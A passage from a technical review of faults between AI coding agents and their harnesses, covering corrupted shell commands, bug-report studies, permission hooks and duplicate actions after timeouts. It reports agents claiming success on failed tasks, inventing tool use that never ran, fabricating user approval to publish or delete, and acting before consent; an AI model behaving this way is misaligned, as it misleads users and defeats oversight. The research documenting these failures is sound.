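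By this method, the path caused 306 of the 426 errors, the model 84 and a second interpreter 36. Of the 306, 253 were commands that Git Bash had cut short. Git Bash cut only 11 commands in the replay because the replay used the shortest version of Claude Code's wrapper, whose length varies between sessions. In 231 of the 306 cases, the command exceeded the limit only with the longer wrapper from the original session. The count of 1,199 changed calls is therefore too low.

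Yang and colleagues then tested whether someone reading only the transcripts would reach the same conclusions. Two people labelled a sample of 117 failures and agreed on 102. The path had caused 56 of those 102. The researchers gave the same failures to three automated judges from *Who&When*, earlier work on finding which agent and step caused a failure. Each judge is a language model. One reads the whole log at once, one reads it step by step, and one repeatedly halves it.

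| Method | Path faults it identified, of 56 | Other failures it blamed on the path, of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading everything at once | 0 | 0 |
| Judge reading step by step | 29 | 20 |
| Judge halving the log | 25 | 20 |
| Parser and witness | 54 | 1 |

The judge that read everything at once attributed 97 of the 102 failures (95.1%) to the model. The abstract presents this as the result of judging from transcripts in general, but it comes from only one of the three judges. The other two often attributed failures to the path, but with accuracy barely above chance. All three ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and a current model might do better. The 306 of 426 figure is a better estimate of how common path faults are than the 56 of 102, because the researchers chose the 102 by drawing a fixed-size sample from each of their method's verdicts. However, the 306 of 426 figure relies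 on the method itself.

Transcripts also contain clues that these judges did not use. Anyone can check whether the model's text in the transcript parses, and a careful reader can spot an impossible line number. Silent changes usually leave no such clues, and only a record of what each hop received would establish whether the call changed.

This affects other research, because most studies of agent failure rely on transcripts. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench by hand and attributed most failures to epistemic errors, roughly, mistaken beliefs about the task or the machine. A failure caused by a misleading error message would look much the same in a transcript. The harnesses in that study include Terminus-2, where Yang and colleagues found changed keystrokes in about 3% of scored runs. A fault that rare can't account for most failures,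 so the main finding of Zhao and colleagues probably stands for Terminus-2. A similar study of Windows sessions would first need to check whether tool calls arrive unchanged.

### What agents do after a changed call

In the developers' sessions, the agent recovered from 162 of the 306 path errors by retrying, which took two to eight steps. It gave up on 30 after retrying and never retried the other 114. A call that eventually succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as a clean request.

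Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, IEC-Bench, from the faults in the recordings to study this behaviour under controlled conditions. Its core is 67 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair need the same tool calls, but only one contains text that triggers a fault. The benchmark also has 10 multi-line programs, 135 chains in which each step uses earlier results, and 46 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Four models ran it over six execution paths.

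Two of the paths matter most here. In the one-argument launch, which Codex uses, the harness gives PowerShell the whole command as one argument. In the appended launch, which Aider uses, the harness adds the command to the end of a longer command line, so the call can change both on its way into PowerShell and on its way out. When the models had only a shell tool, they passed 4 to 11 of the 67 fault-triggering tasks on the appended launch, compared with 38 to 46 on a path that delivers calls intact.

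Agents often didn't notice that they had failed, and reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%) on fault-triggering tasks and multi-line programs as complete. This figure includes failures where every call arrived intact, so it doesn't isolate the effect of calls changing on the way. It also comes from benchmark tasks that the researchers designed to trigger faults, not from the developers' sessions.

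A smaller test used more models. Each of 13 models had three attempts at committing a change to a project's history with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the appended launch then damaged it. The intended message ended up in the history in 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success although the message was wrong.

In another task, agents had to run a test file named `test_app (v2) & more.py`. The same 13 models quoted the name correctly, and two others, running locally, left it unquoted. The first command failed in all 45 runs. PowerShell reported an error about the ampersand even when the name had been quoted. The 13 models then revised their correct commands and took between two and seven steps to finish.

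The path can also change which model scores higher. With direct structured calls, Qwen2.5-72B answered 29 more chains than Hermes-3, another open model. On the one-argument launch it answered 2 fewer, and after the researchers repaired that path it again answered more, by 5. Task instructions can also be cut off. When a harness on Windows passed the instructions for the 46 Terminal-Bench tasks to Qwen Code as a command-line argument, 33 of them ended at the first line break. On the 10 tasks with agent runs, every run that received its instructions this way scored zero. With the same instructions in a file, Qwen Code passed 6 of 30 runs, close to its 7 of 30 on Linux.

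### Repairing the hop

Each further parser removes another layer of quotation marks, so adding more is an unreliable way to replace lost ones. When Yang and colleagues re-quoted every argument, they corrected only 3 of 30 planted faults. Their repair, INTACT, sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it puts the command in a file and passes the wrapper a short instruction to run that file. For the appended launch, it encodes the script as text with no quotation marks or spaces, and PowerShell decodes it on arrival.

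No such channel exists where the affected version of PowerShell (5.1) passes arguments to another program. There INTACT writes each argument *s* in a form that the program will decode back to *s*:

```
native(s) = ""                    if s is empty
native(s) = " esc(s) β(s) "       if s contains white space
native(s) = esc(s)                otherwise
```

The spaces around `esc(s)` and `β(s)` are only for legibility. `esc(s)` puts a backslash before each double quote and doubles any backslashes directly in front of it. `β(s)` repeats any backslashes at the end of *s*. For example, the folder name `C:\my files\` becomes `"C:\my files\\"`. With a single backslash at the end, the program would treat the closing quotation mark as part of the name.

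In a bug report on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user says the agent wiped much of a work drive while trying to delete one folder. The user blames a backslash before a closing quotation mark. The report, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, is a single user's diagnosis and doesn't establish whether the model or the harness wrote the faulty quotation marks.

INTACT rejects a call when no form of it would arrive unchanged, as with a multi-line command under `cmd.exe`, and returns a message explaining what didn't run and why.

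The most convincing test of the repair does not use the model. Yang and colleagues took task pairs in which the ordinary version had passed and the fault-triggering version had failed. They replayed the agent's recorded actions unchanged, repaired only the hops they had identified, and checked whether the task now passed.

| Path | Failed pairs with a changed call | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
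| Claude Code's Bash launch | 22 | 20 |
| PowerShell, one-argument launch | 70 | 48 |
| PowerShell, appended launch | 81 | 69 |
| All | 173 | 137 |

As a control, they applied the same treatment to 187 failed pairs in which no call had changed, and none passed. Since the agent's actions were identical in each replay, the repair must account for the 137 recoveries. Of the 36 pairs that still failed, 22 failed at an action that no hop had changed, and 12 could not pass because the agent had given up after a misleading error. INTACT could not render the remaining two.

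In the appended launch, one fault hides another. Fixing only the way into PowerShell recovered 31 of the 69 pairs, fixing only the way out recovered none, and fixing both recovered all 69. A test that bypasses only the wrapper, like the one in the earlier QuoteBench study, detects 51 of the 137 losses.

In live agent runs, the repair helped most on the worst launch path. On the appended launch, three models together passed 26 of 201 tasks without the repair and 127 with it. On Claude Code's Bash launch, the total rose from 109 to 125.

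Telling the two Qwen2.5 models about the fault made no significant difference to their results. When the tool result contained the call as sent, the call as received and the name of the responsible hop, they answered only 7 and 12 of 135 chains on the one-argument launch, and 0 and 3 on the appended launch. Giving one model a description of the path in advance lowered its passed tasks from 50 to 36, partly because it began joining commands with `&&`, which PowerShell 5.1 rejects. Retrying recovered part of the loss caused by the fault. With ten attempts per task on the appended launch and a method called Reflexion, in which the model reviews each failure before trying again, the three models passed 50 of 201 tasks, compared with 181 with ten attempts and the repair.

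All three models in these comparisons date from 2024, so a stronger model might make better use of the explanation. But it would still have to work out how to write the command so that it arrives intact after every hop, which the harness can do once for all models.

In the developers' sessions, a version of INTACT for Claude Code rerouted 3,577 calls and typically added 4 milliseconds to each. None of the rerouted calls that ran had changed. The researchers also deploy INTACT in a commercial product, so they have an interest in the result, but they have released the Claude Code version for others to test. Rerouting can create a new gap between approval and action, because a policy layer that received only an instruction to run a file would approve contents it had not checked. The Claude Code version avoids this by applying the permission rules to the original command. However, the transcript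 shows only the short instruction, with the first line of the command as a comment, so logs need to keep the file as well.

Anthropic has since fixed part of the problem. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's notes, version 2.1.335 in early December fixed a bug that truncated long Bash commands on their way to Git Bash. On the Pro and Max plans, Claude Code now either delivers these commands whole or refuses them with a message. A new setting lets administrators keep each command in one argument for other software that matches command lines, but long commands may then fail. The notes for that version don't mention merged backslashes, which caused all 535 silent changes in the recorded Bash calls.

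## Bug reports: malformed messages and mistaken permissions

The replays measured one kind of fault closely, mostly in shell commands on Windows. Bug reports cover many more faults and harnesses, in less detail. For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues collected every issue that users had opened by April 2026 on the public trackers of four projects. Two, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, are harnesses that people run directly. The other two, LangChain and CrewAI, are frameworks for building agents around a model of the developer's choice.

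### Bugs that need both a model and a harness

Chen and colleagues looked for "agent-reactive" bugs, which appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly. Someone who inspected only the harness or only the model would miss them.

The trackers held 32,373 issues. Keyword filters removed feature requests, questions and bugs that never reach a model, such as failed installations, which left 11,288. The researchers kept the 3,037 with enough discussion or a linked code change and read them by hand. They classed 255 (8.4%) as agent-reactive: 90 from Gemini-CLI, 82 from Codex, 47 from LangChain and 36 from CrewAI.

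| Symptom | What the user sees | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | a fluent answer or a finished edit that is wrong, with no warning | 108 |
| Crash | the session ends or becomes unusable | 71 |
| Error in the output | a raw error message in place of a reply | 34 |
| Retry loop | the same failing action, over and over | 33 |
| Hang | a "working" state that never ends | 9 |

The 8.4% is a share of much-discussed bug reports. It cannot be read as a failure rate in use, because nobody counted the sessions that ran without trouble. A fault is counted only if someone noticed it, reported it and drew others into the discussion. Silent errors are the most undercounted, since the 108 are only those that a user eventually caught, typically by comparing the agent's answer with the tool log or the files on disk. The counts also cannot be used to rank the four projects, because a LangChain issue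 needed both a linked code change and three commenters to qualify, whereas either was enough for Codex and Gemini-CLI.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the 255 reports by the model behaviour that triggered the bug. In the largest group, 67 reports, the model ignored an instruction but wrote well-formed text. Three other groups bear more directly on the control channel. In 62 reports, the model called a real tool with arguments the harness didn't expect. In 49, its output didn't match the template the parser required, and in 20, it stated something that had not happened.

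### One kind of malformed call, several outcomes

CrewAI agents can ask each other questions through a tool called `ask_question`, which takes an argument named `coworker`. In one report, the model left that argument out. CrewAI set it to `None`, Python's empty value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool's code then called `startswith` on that value, and Python raised an error. The user saw only `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`, which doesn't show that an argument was missing. Other users shared workarounds in the thread, which worked for some people but not others.

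The 62 reports of unexpected arguments look very different from one project to the next:

| Project | Silent error | Crash | Error in the output | Retry loop | Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-CLI | 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| CrewAI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues trace the pattern to the part of the harness that catches the bad value. LangChain's wrappers often pass the Python exception upwards until it ends the program. CrewAI often shows the raw error as if it were the tool's output. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model and lets it try again. The explanation is plausible, but the reports involve different models, tools and tasks. A direct test would send the same malformed call through all four projects.

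Returning the error to the model works only if the model can use it. Gemini-CLI's `replace` tool swaps one passage in a file for another, and the old passage has to match the file exactly. In one report, the model supplied a passage that didn't match, and the tool returned a no-occurrences error. The model reread the file, made the same mistake, and repeated this cycle until it reached the iteration limit or the user closed the session. Each round uses tokens and adds another failed attempt to the model's context.

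Sometimes the harness accepts an argument that a later program misreads. A Gemini-CLI user's agent wrote a commit message containing backticks, which programmers use to set off code. The shell treated the text between the backticks as a command, and that text vanished from the message. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of changed call, and here too the model had supplied a valid string.

Template conflicts arise one step earlier, when the parser can't find a call at all. The most popular report in the collection, with 124 thumbs-up reactions and 81 comments, concerns a LangChain agent running on flan-t5-xl, a small open model from Google. LangChain's parser required labels for the thought, the action and the action's input, but the model wrote "Assistant, how can I help you today?", and the parser raised an exception. LangChain had 23 template conflicts, 18 of which ended in a crash.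 Codex and Gemini-CLI had only ten between them, possibly because each company designs its own model and harness to use similar formats.

### Commands that time out

In one Codex report, the model ran an ordinary shell command that started a second process and then exceeded its time limit. Codex killed the main process but not the second one, which still held open the pipes that carry the command's output. A pipe's output ends only when every process writing to it has closed its end, so Codex waited indefinitely and the user saw an agent that was still "working". Chen and colleagues put this among 23 reports in which the model's action was valid but the harness couldn't complete it.

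A timeout can also mislead a later session if the summary that replaces a long history misreports it. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents summaries in Claude Code that recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results. Later sessions relied on those results without checking them, even after the model version changed. A summary can also omit true information. In a Codex report, an agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness compressed its history and left out the edits. The agent then made a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user.

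### A sub-agent that took over its parent's orders

An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own session. Codex can start the sub-agent with a copy of the parent agent's conversation, followed by a handoff message instructing it to treat the next user message as its task. In one report, the sub-agent ignored the handoff message and treated the inherited conversation as its instructions. It acted as a second coordinator and tried to start its own sub-agents.

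Chen and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow instructions, which is fair, since the model had the handoff message. But the harness had also given it an older set of instructions addressed to a different agent. This arrangement may be common. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user who had counted roughly 120 sub-agents in a single Codex thread found that a newer version of Codex's sub-agent feature copies the parent's retained conversation by default, without its reasoning and tool-call records.

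### Reports of work that never happened

In the 20 reports of fabricated statements, the model described an action that never happened or a machine state that didn't exist. One Codex agent told its user that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. A CrewAI agent with a web search tool returned what looked like search results, but the search code never ran.

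Eighteen of the 20 were silent errors, because a false progress report is well-formed text that a parser accepts. The harness has the evidence to catch many of them, because it logs the tools it runs. Comparing the agent's claims with that log would have exposed both of these cases.

### Who should fix it

Users mostly wanted changes to the harness. They wrote a code change for it in 114 of the 255 cases and complained about it in another 49, while only 7 blamed the model alone. The developers' responses were less clear:

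| Developers' response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Merged a fix to the harness | 62 |
| Attributed the problem to the model | 39 |
| Took part, without a clear repair target | 116 |
| Did not take part | 38 |

Developers had merged 43 of the 114 code changes from users. Chen and colleagues count only 19 cases (7%) of open disagreement, in which users and developers pointed to different components, ten of them about ignored instructions. In one case, Codex had overwritten a user's edits to a file. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying a change. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

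These figures count attempted repairs, so they are weak evidence of where the faults lay. Users can rewrite an open-source harness but can't retrain GPT or Gemini, so they will tend to propose changes to the harness whatever the cause. A merged fix may also compensate for a mistake by the model. Developers merged 22 fixes for unexpected arguments and 18 for template conflicts, and many of these only made the harness stricter or more forgiving. For example, Gemini-CLI now rejects a file-reading call without a path. LangChain strips a stray label that models put in front of database queries, and it accepts "Not relevant (NO)" as an answer to a yes-or-no question.

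The split between model and harness also leaves out the service that runs the model. In *Deterministic editToolCall JSON parse failure on cursor-agent*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent reports that when Amazon's cloud served Claude Opus 4.7, every file edit lacked a comma between two fields and failed to parse. Identical calls succeeded whenever Google's cloud served the model. If the user's diagnosis is right, neither a better parser in Cursor nor more training for Claude would address the cause.

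Reproducing a fault would settle many of these disputes, but the fault may appear only with a particular session history. Ronacher couldn't reproduce the extra fields in Claude's edit calls without another user's transcripts. When Ronacher continued that user's session, Claude Opus 4.8 got about 20% of its calls wrong. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the error rate, and strictly enforcing the schema eliminated the errors. A developer who tries the same request in a fresh session could therefore miss the fault and close a valid report. Transcripts help developers reproduce faults, although the replays showed that they are a poor guide to blame.

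### Permission that nobody gave, and a refusal that nobody saw

A harness can run a well-formed call exactly as written but without the permission the user thinks it needs. *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity, Google's code editor. The agent proposed a change, asked "Shall I proceed?" and ended the same message with the call that made the change. The editor ran the call while the user was still reading the proposal.

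The agent wrote in its visible reasoning that it was awaiting confirmation, but the harness did not enforce the wait. A question in the model's prose is only text, and a tool call runs unless the policy layer stops it. The user asked Google to make the harness end the model's turn when it asks such a question. The report also includes the agent's account of its mistake, which deserves little weight because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a complaint.

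Some harnesses discourage the model from asking at all. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes trying to find out why Claude Code kept starting work that nobody had requested. The agent produced a passage from its system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness supplies. According to the passage, the user wasn't watching and couldn't answer questions, so stopping to ask would block the work. But Milco was at the keyboard, so if the agent copied the passage accurately, the harness had misinformed the model about whether anyone was there to consent.

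A permission check can also be attached to the wrong tool. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026), Markus Eisele describes an agent in IBM's Bob Shell that was supposed to edit source code and tests but not the configuration. Eisele wrote a hook to check the path of every edit and attached it to the tool `write_file`. The agent made its edits with `apply_diff`, so the hook never ran. Because the edits were correct and the tests passed, only the tool calls showed that the check had been skipped.

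Eisele then extended the hook to four editing tools, and it blocked an edit it should have allowed. The hook looked for the call's arguments under `input`, the field name in the documentation, and couldn't find them. It accepted the same edits once Eisele had added other possible field names. The two mistakes support Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default, since only the one that blocked an edit was noticed immediately. The hook still didn't check shell commands, which can also change files.

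*My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing* (Saxton, 2026) describes the opposite problem, a refusal that almost nobody would have seen. Saxton planned a two-week comparison of a new search tool with an old one. The agents' instructions told them to try the new tool first and fall back on the old one, and the new service answered correctly when Saxton called it directly. But Saxton had never added it to any allow list. An agent that asked for it would have been refused, then followed its instructions, used the old tool and returned a reasonable answer. The only trace would have been one line in the transcript.

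Saxton found the gap on the first day by running a job on its normal schedule, with only the permissions that a scheduled job has. If Saxton had missed it, the trial would have compared the old tool with itself and found a perfect match. The earlier direct call had not tested permissions, because it bypassed the policy layer. Every component worked as configured, so a search for error messages would not have found the problem.

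### Confusion over who wrote a message

Consent often reaches an agent as a message from the user, so a policy layer has to identify which messages are the user's. The classifier that approves calls in Claude Code depends on the "user" label being right, because it receives only user messages and tool calls. Anthropic removes the model's messages and the tools' output, which prevents the model's arguments from influencing the verdict.

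Several people have reported Claude acting on consent that it wrote itself. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude replied that Dwyer had written the message. Claude then corrected the errors and republished the article, so there was no lasting harm.

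Young, in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, saw the same thing in sessions where Claude monitored training runs unattended. Claude wrote itself messages labeled as coming from a human. Some were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them. A commenter on Young's post gave a clearer record. Claude had asked whether to commit some changes. The harness then announced that a background agent had finished, and Claude wrote "Yes, please commit" and an instruction about a default setting. Claude had begun reading a file when the user interrupted.

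In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer suspects that the harness labels the model's internal messages as the user's. According to an update to the article, several readers doubted this because people had reported similar behaviour in other interfaces and models, often when a conversation had nearly filled the model's context window. The commenter's record also points to the model, because Claude Code displays the invented "yes" as the model's output, not typed input. The harness may have contributed by sending a notice where the user's answer belonged. Anthropic has since added a line to such notices saying that no human has replied, to keep agents from acting on invented approvals.

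Experimental evidence supports a cause inside the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge who wrote a passage partly by its style and layout, even though reserved markers identify the true source, and that attackers can exploit this.

In other cases the harness does supply words that the user never wrote. A Cursor user's agent offered options A, B and C, then acted on the message "I choose B", which the user had not sent. In the thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The editor sometimes sent the model a message that its reply had been interrupted and that it should continue, although the reply was complete. The model also sometimes repeated the tags that Cursor wraps around a user's words, and the result looked like a real user message. Together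 the bugs produced a loop that used up part of the user's quota. Staff later reported that the false interruptions were much less common in newer versions, but that they were still working on the false user messages. Claude Code had a related bug, since fixed, in which the harness treated the arrival of a scheduled task as keyboard input, which could approve a pending action.

None of these reports gives a frequency, but Anthropic has published upper limits from monitoring its internal traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a session in which the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!" and reset the counter. Anthropic places this in a group of erratic behaviours that together appeared in fewer than 0.001% of monitored completions. In another session,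 the model fabricated the explicit user approval required for a deletion. That case belongs to a group of workarounds seen in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model response, and an agent's session can contain hundreds, so the share of affected sessions could be considerably higher.

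## Experiments on command delivery and ambiguous results

Bug reports rarely show what was at fault, because nobody can rerun the session with only one thing changed. Experiments can change one thing at a time, by sending the same reply along two different paths or by returning the same error message for different outcomes.

### The same reply on two paths

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests command delivery with 56 tasks in 14 families, such as writing a file, renaming files or saving a change in Git. Each family has one plain task and three with awkward text. One task asks for a file containing a backslash, backticks, both kinds of quotation mark and `$(pwd)`, which Bash would normally replace with the name of the current folder.

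The model gets one attempt and replies with a single Bash command. A checker then inspects the exact final state, such as the bytes in a file or the history in Git, so any command that produces the right state passes. The checkers rejected all 197 final states that the researchers deliberately corrupted.

The experiment varies what the model is told about the path independently of the path itself. The "direct" prompt says that Bash will run the reply exactly as written. The "parser" prompt changes one sentence to say that the reply *R* will be placed inside double quotation marks in a longer command, `bash -c "R"`. It gives no advice on quoting. The researchers then ran each stored reply both directly and through this added parser.

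An added parser can break an ordinary command. Suppose the model writes `grep -c "total cost" report.txt` to count the lines in a report that contain "total cost". On the longer path, this becomes `bash -c "grep -c "total cost" report.txt"`. The outer shell treats the model's first quotation mark as the end of the quoted string, so the inner shell runs only `grep -c total` and never opens the report.

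The table shows how many of the 56 tasks each model passed:

| Model | Direct prompt, direct path | Direct prompt, added parser | Parser prompt, added parser | Parser prompt, direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 53 | 17 | 51 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 16 | 50 | 28 |
| Opus-5 | 54 | 17 | 50 | 24 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 55 | 14 | 45 | 19 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 54 | 16 | 33 | 38 |
| Opus-4.8 | 51 | 15 | 32 | 35 |
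| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 17 | 17 | 47 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 44 | 11 | 8 | 45 |

A conventional test would compare GPT-5.6-sol's 53 passes on the direct path with its 51 on the longer one. The gap is 2 tasks, or 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the added parser hardly matters. But the 51 passes come from new replies, written by a model that knew about the parser. When the original replies go through the parser, only 17 pass:

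```
51 − 53 = (17 − 53) + (51 − 17)
   −2   =    −36    +     34        (tasks)
  −3.6  =   −64.3   +    60.7       (percentage points)
```

The parser lowered scores by 55.4 to 73.2 points across the eight models. Six of them regained 30.4 to 60.7 points when they knew about it, while Qwen3.5-27B regained nothing and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did slightly worse. Scores fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points on the plain tasks alone, so the losses weren't limited to tasks with awkward text.

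The replies were identical on both paths, so the parser must have caused the loss. Li and colleagues confirmed this by correctly escaping each reply when inserting it into the longer command. All 292 commands that the parser had broken passed again, and the 33 that had failed on the direct path still failed. Saving the reply as a temporary script worked equally well, which is consistent with the INTACT repair's use of a file. Checking the commands beforehand would have helped much less. ShellCheck, which looks for mistakes in shell commands, flagged only 34.6% of the commands that failed solely because of the parser, since each command was well formed when the model wrote it.

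When the prompt describes the parser, the model adapts its replies to that parser. GPT-5.6-sol's adapted replies passed only 31 tasks on the direct path. In another test, the prompt described a wrapper with single quotation marks, and the model's replies passed 53 tasks on that wrapper but 10 on the one with double quotation marks. An incorrect description of the path could therefore do as much harm as no description.

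More reasoning doesn't make a command safe on a path that the model doesn't know about. With the added parser in place, raising Opus-4.8 from its lowest effort setting to its highest increased the number of tasks it passed from 22 to 53 with the parser prompt, but only from 16 to 17 with the direct prompt.

The path can also change which model scores higher. Gemini-3.5-Flash beat GPT-5.6-sol by one task on the direct path but lost to it by 18 on the longer one. Both models were told which path they were on. Four other pairs of models also changed order, but the margins were too small to mean much.

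The added parser is artificial, but it closely imitates a real one. Programmers often run commands on another machine through `ssh`, and the remote shell parses the command again. The researchers replayed the replies to the direct prompt through a real `ssh` connection, though to the same machine. Seven models lost exactly as many tasks as with the added parser, and the eighth differed by one. Five of the 17 public bug reports that the researchers kept when designing the tasks involved a second parser, but they chose those reports to cover different faults, so the proportion doesn't show how often agents encounter a second parser.

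These results help explain why Yang and colleagues saw no improvement when they told two Qwen2.5 models about a faulty path. The weakest models in QuoteBench didn't benefit from a description of the parser either, while the strongest recovered most of their losses. But QuoteBench describes only one parser, with simple, well-documented rules. A strong model might still struggle with several hops, or with PowerShell's less regular treatment of quotation marks.

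### Success codes on failed tasks

When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that is conventionally zero for success. Harnesses often pass this code to the model. In a separate part of QuoteBench, six models wrote commands that ran without the added parser, either as plain replies or as shell tool calls. The researchers ran every command with two versions of the standard Unix tools, which gave four sets of 4,368 runs.

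Between 116 and 222 runs in each set left the wrong final state. Of these failures, 23.4% to 47.0% returned exit code zero. They made up only about 1% of all runs, but an agent that relied on the exit code would have mistaken each for a success. The exit code may still have been correct, because a command can write the wrong text to a file without causing any error that Bash can detect.

An agent can also give the expected answer but leave the wrong final state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that handled a $15.50 payment and reported, as the task required, that the customer had earned 155 loyalty points. It had also repeated the checkout, so the customer's balance was 310. The checks on the agent's actions, their order and its answer all passed, and only a check of the account caught the duplicate.

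### Done, failed, refused or unknown

A result needs to distinguish at least four situations, because each calls for a different next step:

| Meaning | State of the action | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| Done | It took effect | Continue |
| Failed | It had no effect and won't have one later | Fix the cause or try again |
| Refused | The policy layer or the service rejected it before it ran | Change the request, wait or ask |
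| Unknown | It may have taken effect, or may still do so | Find out, or retry in a way that can't repeat the effect |

*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) strictly separates definite failures, where the action is known not to have happened, from unknown outcomes, where it is known only that no acceptable response arrived. Timeouts are usually unknown outcomes, because the action and the report of it can fail separately. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calls these the effect channel and the response channel.

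The largest test of what agents do with unknown outcomes comes from Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. It injects faults into the agent's requests and keeps a hidden ledger of every action that took effect. Nine models and three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) produced 25,930 runs. The six strongest models repeated actions at very different rates, depending on what had happened to the request:

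| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the response got lost | a timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect | a server error | 8% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | a timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | success | 74% |

In the first case, the models usually looked up the record, found that the action had happened and continued without repeating it. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those runs, and in 47% of runs after the misleading server error. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, found a similar weakness by returning the same server error whether or not a write had taken effect. The weaker of their 16 models then failed 34% of the tasks they had previously passed.

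Agents did much better when the response made clear that nothing had happened. In LIMBO, they created duplicates in only 0.4% of runs after messages such as "busy, retry later" or an error about a renamed field. LIMBO includes these refusals by the service but none by a policy layer.

Each instruction in LIMBO also encouraged caution by ending with a request that every action happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the weaker and faster models duplicated actions much more often, while the strongest were unaffected. Ordinary users rarely add such a request, so LIMBO probably understates how often weaker models duplicate actions in normal use.

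### When checking first isn't enough

Checking whether a request took effect before retrying it does not prevent duplicates when the original request is still on its way. Suppose an agent asks a service to publish a post, and the request times out. The agent looks for the post ten seconds later, finds nothing and sends the request again. The second request succeeds, then the first one arrives, and the post appears twice.

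Li proves that no amount of checking can remove this risk unless the agent knows how late a request can arrive. Consider a service that has no way to recognise a repeated request, and two possible worlds after a timeout:

1. The request never ran. To complete the task, the agent has to send it again. Suppose its strategy always does so within time *T*.
2. The request will take effect after a delay δ. A lookup may also lag behind the service's true state by up to λ.

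If δ > *T* + λ, every lookup before the retry gives the same answer in both worlds, so the agent does the same thing in both. In the second world, the action therefore happens twice. A strategy that never resends avoids the duplicate but can't complete the task in the first world.

Agents in LIMBO rarely waited usefully. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request created a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose records take a known time to update. These agents counted the update time from the timeout, but it starts only when the delayed request takes effect. When the researcher made the harness wait two minutes before checking, the action happened exactly once in 99% of runs, because the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait raised the figure only to 84%.

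The strongest models duplicated more vulnerable actions when they could look up the record (28% to 31%) than when they couldn't (13%). Without a record to check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened. This result favours asking for help, though a real operator might not know the answer either.

The more dependable remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key only once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. When every relevant service in LIMBO accepted keys, the agents attached them in 98% of runs without further help, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. After a delayed request, 432 retries reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without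 a key or had changed the key for the retry.

Other safeguards in the service can also prevent duplicate actions. In *UndoBench* (2026), simple retries after a lost response duplicated the action in all 400 trials where nothing blocked repeats, but caused no duplicates in a database task where the database rejected a second identical entry.

Keys help only if the model chooses the right one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40. Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time under both wordings. The first label implies that the key is useful, so the prompt partly caused Luna's mistakes.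 A harness could avoid the problem by attaching the valid key automatically.

Liu and colleagues also score the decision separately from its outcome. If a lookup after a timeout finds nothing, the request may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without appearing in the records yet. A retry without the valid key works in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two, so they count it as unjustified even when it works. A benchmark that scored only the final state would give credit for a retry that worked by luck.

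Agents rarely noticed their duplicates. In LIMBO, they reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicate, so their final messages were little help in finding these errors.

### Giving the model a better account

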